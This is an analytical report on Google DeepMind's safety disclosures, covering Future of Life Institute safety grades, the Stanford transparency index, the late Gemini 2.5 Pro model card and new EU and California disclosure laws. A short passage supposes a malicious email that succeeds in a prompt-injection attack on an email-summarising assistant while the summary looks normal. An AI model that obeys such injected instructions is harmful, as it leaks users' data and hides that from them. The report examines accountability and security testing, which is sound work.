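The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades the leading AI developers about twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that July, staff gathered evidence on 33 indicators in six areas. Six outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), also published in July, used 37 indicators and seven experts, four of whom had graded the year before.

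| Area | Google DeepMind, July 2025 | Google DeepMind, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | C- (1.76 out of 4.3) | C (2.01 out of 4.3) |
| Risk assessment | C- | C+ |
| Current harms | C+ | C |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | C |
| Existential safety | D- | D |
| Governance and accountability | D | C- |
| Information sharing | B | B- |

Google got a C in the December 2025 edition, which came between these two. Fortune (2025) reported that Google was in the top three with Anthropic and OpenAI.

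The 2025 edition assessed Google on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The institute's overview for the experts listed the model card at 17 pages, compared with 122 for Anthropic's Claude 4 models and 31.5 for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Google compared better on content than on length. The institute rated its account of its hacking tests as highly detailed and OpenAI's as only moderately detailed. But Google did much worse on outside testing, which it covered in half a page without naming any testers, while OpenAI named five organisations.

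The overview also noted that Google considered the release a "Preview" and planned to publish a technical report later. Google had already published that report on 17 June, a week before the institute stopped collecting evidence. If the experts relied on the overview, they graded Google without its longest document on the model. The institute could have caught this, but Google would have avoided the problem by publishing earlier.

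No indicator in either edition measures how soon after a release a company publishes its safety results. A developer that published everything on launch day could get the same grade as one that waited a month, if both met the institute's deadline. The rise in Google's grade therefore doesn't show that the delay was harmless.

Google ranked above OpenAI in the first edition, in December 2024, but below it in July 2025. In the institute's press release, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*, Hardin (2025) attributed the change to OpenAI having published its whistleblowing policy and answered the institute's survey, neither of which Google had done. The release did not mention Google's late model card.

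### Why the experts doubted Google in 2026

By the summer of 2026 Google had answered the survey, and the institute praised its updated Frontier Safety Framework for covering manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. The experts still found its model cards slightly less detailed than those of Anthropic and OpenAI. They also objected that Google had no formal audit and had dropped earlier commitments to pause development. They could not tell who inside the company could stop a release without its executives' agreement.

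The Future of Life Institute concluded that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' conduct, which made the companies' commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The experts distrusted Google's word mainly because of its stance on regulation. They saw a gap between what Demis Hassabis says in public and how Google behaves in politics, where they found it "largely uncooperative on policy".

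A change in the grading categories may also explain the slightly lower grade for information sharing. Between the two editions, the institute moved companies' records on AI regulation from governance to information sharing. If the experts disliked Google's record, the move would have lowered its information-sharing grade and raised its governance grade even if Google had changed nothing.

The 2026 edition also tracks the Seoul commitments, mostly by checking whether each company has published a safety framework. It lists Google's framework as published, with implementation "in progress", and Anthropic's and Meta's as "substantially implemented". That check would not have shown the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google had a framework throughout.

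The institute is not neutral. It launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026, and its indicators include whether a company answers its survey and whether the company has endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute lists among its own projects. Outside experts choose the grades, but the institute selects the evidence they use. The institute also cannot verify what companies report about themselves, which it acknowledges is a significant limitation.

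### Stanford's transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. Ten companies averaged 37 in the first edition, from October 2023, according to Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues. In December 2025, 13 companies averaged 40, which Stanford University (2025) called "a significant decline" from 2024.

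Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Google, whose entry covered Gemini 2.5, among seven companies that submitted their own transparency reports. The researchers had to prepare reports for the other six, including Anthropic. In this case, Google was more cooperative than Anthropic, which has the best grade on the AI Safety Index.

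The lower average doesn't show how transparent Google was about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time. Either change could lower the average even if no company disclosed less than before. The index also covers subjects such as training data, environmental impact and data workers' pay, so a developer can lose many points for reasons unrelated to its safety tests.

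One of the researchers, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) states that the team had finalised all the scores by then and that a colleague reviewed Klyman's work.

### Trust that users can check, and trust they can't

These ratings record how experts judged the published evidence, not whether the public or Google's customers trusted Gemini less. Measuring that would require a survey that questioned the same customers before and after they learned of the late card, or compared people who knew about it with similar people who did not. Growth in Gemini's use would not show whether trust fell, since people may use a product they only half trust because it is free or already built into their email.

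Tulsee Doshi, who had defended the missing card in April 2025, described a year later how she thinks users come to trust a model. In an interview with Fast Company Middle East, *Google DeepMind’s Tulsee Doshi says AI’s next phase depends on user trust* (2026), she said Hassabis had asked her for an update on a model's results, so she had Gemini Spark collect the figures and make a slide deck. She checked every number by hand and found them all correct. After doing this a few times, she said, "you start building trust".

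This is good advice about accuracy, because a user can compare the numbers in a slide with their source, but it doesn't work for security. Suppose an office manager lets Gemini summarise her email every morning for a year and finds every summary correct. She has learned that Gemini summarises ordinary email well, but almost nothing about what it would do with a malicious email, because she may never have received one. If she did receive one and the attack worked, the summary might still have looked normal.

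Users can judge for themselves whether Gemini is useful, but they have to rely on someone who has attacked it to know how well it resists attack. Published test results therefore matter more for a security claim than for most other product claims.

Doshi said that Google now tests for sycophancy and for the safety of agents, and builds guardrails around its products. She did not discuss model cards or safety reports in the published interview, and the interviewer didn't ask about them.

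### Why a late report can weaken a true claim

Suppose a school was deciding in the first week of April 2025 whether to let its staff use Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google said it had tested the model, and it may have, but the school could not see the results. By the time Google published them on 28 April, the staff might have been using the model for three weeks. Even an accurate report would have come too late to help the school decide.

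Before Google published a report, outsiders also couldn't tell whether the tests were unfinished or the write-up was just slow. That uncertainty could reasonably make them less confident in Google's safety claims.

How far a missing report should lower a reader's confidence that the tests were finished depends on the company's habits. For example, a developer might finish its tests before 90 of 100 launches and publish a report on launch day for 70% of those 90. The other 27 would come without a report, as would the 10 launches with unfinished tests. Of these 37 launches without a report, 27, or 73%, would have finished tests, so the reader's confidence should fall from 90% to 73%.

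Now suppose that even developers who have finished their tests publish on launch day only 10% of the time. Then 81 of the 90 finished launches come without a report, and a missing report lowers the reader's confidence that the tests were finished only from 90% to 89%. The numbers are invented, but the second case is closer to Google's in early 2025. Google had also published the card for Gemini 2.0 Flash late, so the missing card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was weaker evidence of unfinished tests than it would have been from a company that normally published on time.

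A habit of publishing late is a poor defence of Google. Readers still have no results when they need them, and they can't treat a missing report as a warning sign, because a launch with a real problem looks just like all the others.

Even if Google published its report on launch day, the school would still have to believe Google's account of the tests. The 2025 safety index noted that no company had commissioned an independent check of its internal safety tests, so readers had to accept the reported results "on trust".

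### The case for judging the paper alone

An obvious objection is that the late reports do not affect the claim Google made in May 2025, which rests on the paper by Shi and colleagues. If the paper's experiments were sound, the late publication of a different document about different tests does not change that. Scientists do not normally reject a result because its author missed a deadline on another project.

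The objection holds for Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the figures came with the claim. It is weaker for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose figures came four weeks later, and it does not apply to the Gemini 3 claim, which had no figures.

Even for Flash, readers have to trust to some extent that Google ran its tests properly and did not leave out worse results. Two of the three attack methods used probabilities from inside Gemini that outsiders cannot see, so nobody else can repeat those tests exactly. Google's record of late and thin documents is a reason for some doubt, though the unflattering results in its technical report count in its favour.

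Outsiders can also test a released model without Google's help. By 12 June 2025, Stanford researchers had tested the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on HarmBench, which measures resistance to jailbreaks. According to the Future of Life Institute, it scored 0.65 out of 1, compared with 0.92 for Claude 4 Opus and 0.98 for OpenAI's o3. The result doesn't cover prompt injection or compare Gemini 2.5 with older Gemini models, so it doesn't refute Google's claim. But a customer worried about misuse could have learned more from that score than from the safety section of the April model card.

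The late model card should only slightly reduce trust in the prompt-injection results for Gemini 2.5, which are supported by figures and, to some extent, by outside tests. It should reduce trust more in claims that rest on Google's word, such as its April 2025 statement that it had already tested the model.

### What the law now requires

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its promises to publish safety information were voluntary. Since then, the European Union and California have introduced legal duties.

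| Rule | What a developer must disclose | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A public summary of the training data, and technical documentation for regulators on request | From the time the model goes on the EU market | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | A report on severe risks for the EU's AI Office, and a public summary where this is needed to assess or reduce those risks | The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, though the AI Office may accept a short delay | None of its own |
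| California's SB 53 | A public report that includes summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Before or at the same time as deployment | $1 million per violation |

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the power to fine developers followed a year later. Models already on the market, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, have until August 2027 to comply. Google has signed the voluntary code of practice, which signatories can use to show that they comply with the act.

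Much of the information the code requires goes to regulators, not the public. For example, a signatory's report must describe how it intends a model to behave and include the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Google had published neither a detailed description of intended behaviour nor the system prompts of its deployed models. Google may have given both to the AI Office, but customers would still be unable to see them.

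SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closer to what Google's critics wanted, because it requires a public report by the day of deployment. It also defines deployment, the term at the centre of the dispute over the Seoul commitments, as making a model available to others for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

If this law had applied in March 2025, Google might have relied on that exception, since it called the release experimental. But Google would have had difficulty arguing that evaluation was still the main purpose once all its free users had the model.

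The penalties differ enormously. Three percent of Alphabet's 2024 revenue of about $350 billion is about $10.5 billion. A California fine of $1 million would be trivial for the company, although a public finding that it had broken a safety law might worry it more.

Neither law clearly requires Google to tell the public how often prompt injections succeed. California's SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The theft of one user's passport number falls far below those thresholds. Google could comply fully with SB 53 and still call its next model the "most secure yet" without publishing any attack success rates.

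### Why Google published sooner after 2025

Google published Gemini 3's model card on launch day, less than three months after the parliamentarians' letter. The timing could reflect pressure from critics or new regulation, since the EU duties had begun four weeks before the letter and California's governor signed SB 53 a month after it.

The content of Google's reports is more informative than their timing. The signatories' strongest complaint was that Google hadn't named its outside testers, and Google named four when it launched Gemini 3. No law in force at the time required it to name them publicly, so this looks like a response to criticism. However, Google named no outside testers in the cards for the next several models.

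Legal pressure fits the pattern of 2026 better. SB 53 requires a timely summary but not a long report. Until Argon, Google provided roughly that, publishing a model card promptly for every new model but seldom a separate safety report. The Future of Life Institute observed that Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. A law that applies to all five companies is a more likely cause of this shared change than a campaign against one of them.

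Voluntary promises seem to have weakened over the same period. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the institute's findings as a sign that the labs' voluntary system was weakening before governments had built a durable replacement. If that is right, Google was publishing more documents while promising less, and legal duties explain this more easily than a renewed commitment to its voluntary promises.

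Competition is a weaker explanation for the change in 2025, because if Google was trying to match its rivals, it was slow to do so. Anthropic's 122-page card was already public that summer, but the card and report for Gemini 3 Pro totaled only 33 pages in November.

The Argon report is probably so long because the model's capabilities are more dangerous, which is also the reason Google gave. A developer can show fairly briefly that a model is too weak to help with a serious attack. Once it can no longer rule out that the model is approaching a critical level, it has to explain why its safeguards are good enough, which takes far more space. But Google has not always reported dangerous capabilities promptly. It took 34 days to disclose that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an alert threshold for cyber attacks.

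Outside advice may also have influenced the contents of the Argon report. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute urged Google to publish results for models without their safety guardrails, and the report assesses Argon without them. Google would have needed those results anyway to decide which safeguards Argon required, so the advice may have affected only whether it published them.

A future release could help separate these causes. If Google launches a minor Flash model with no new dangerous capabilities and publishes a full report, with named testers, on the same day, neither the law nor the model's risks will have forced it to publish.
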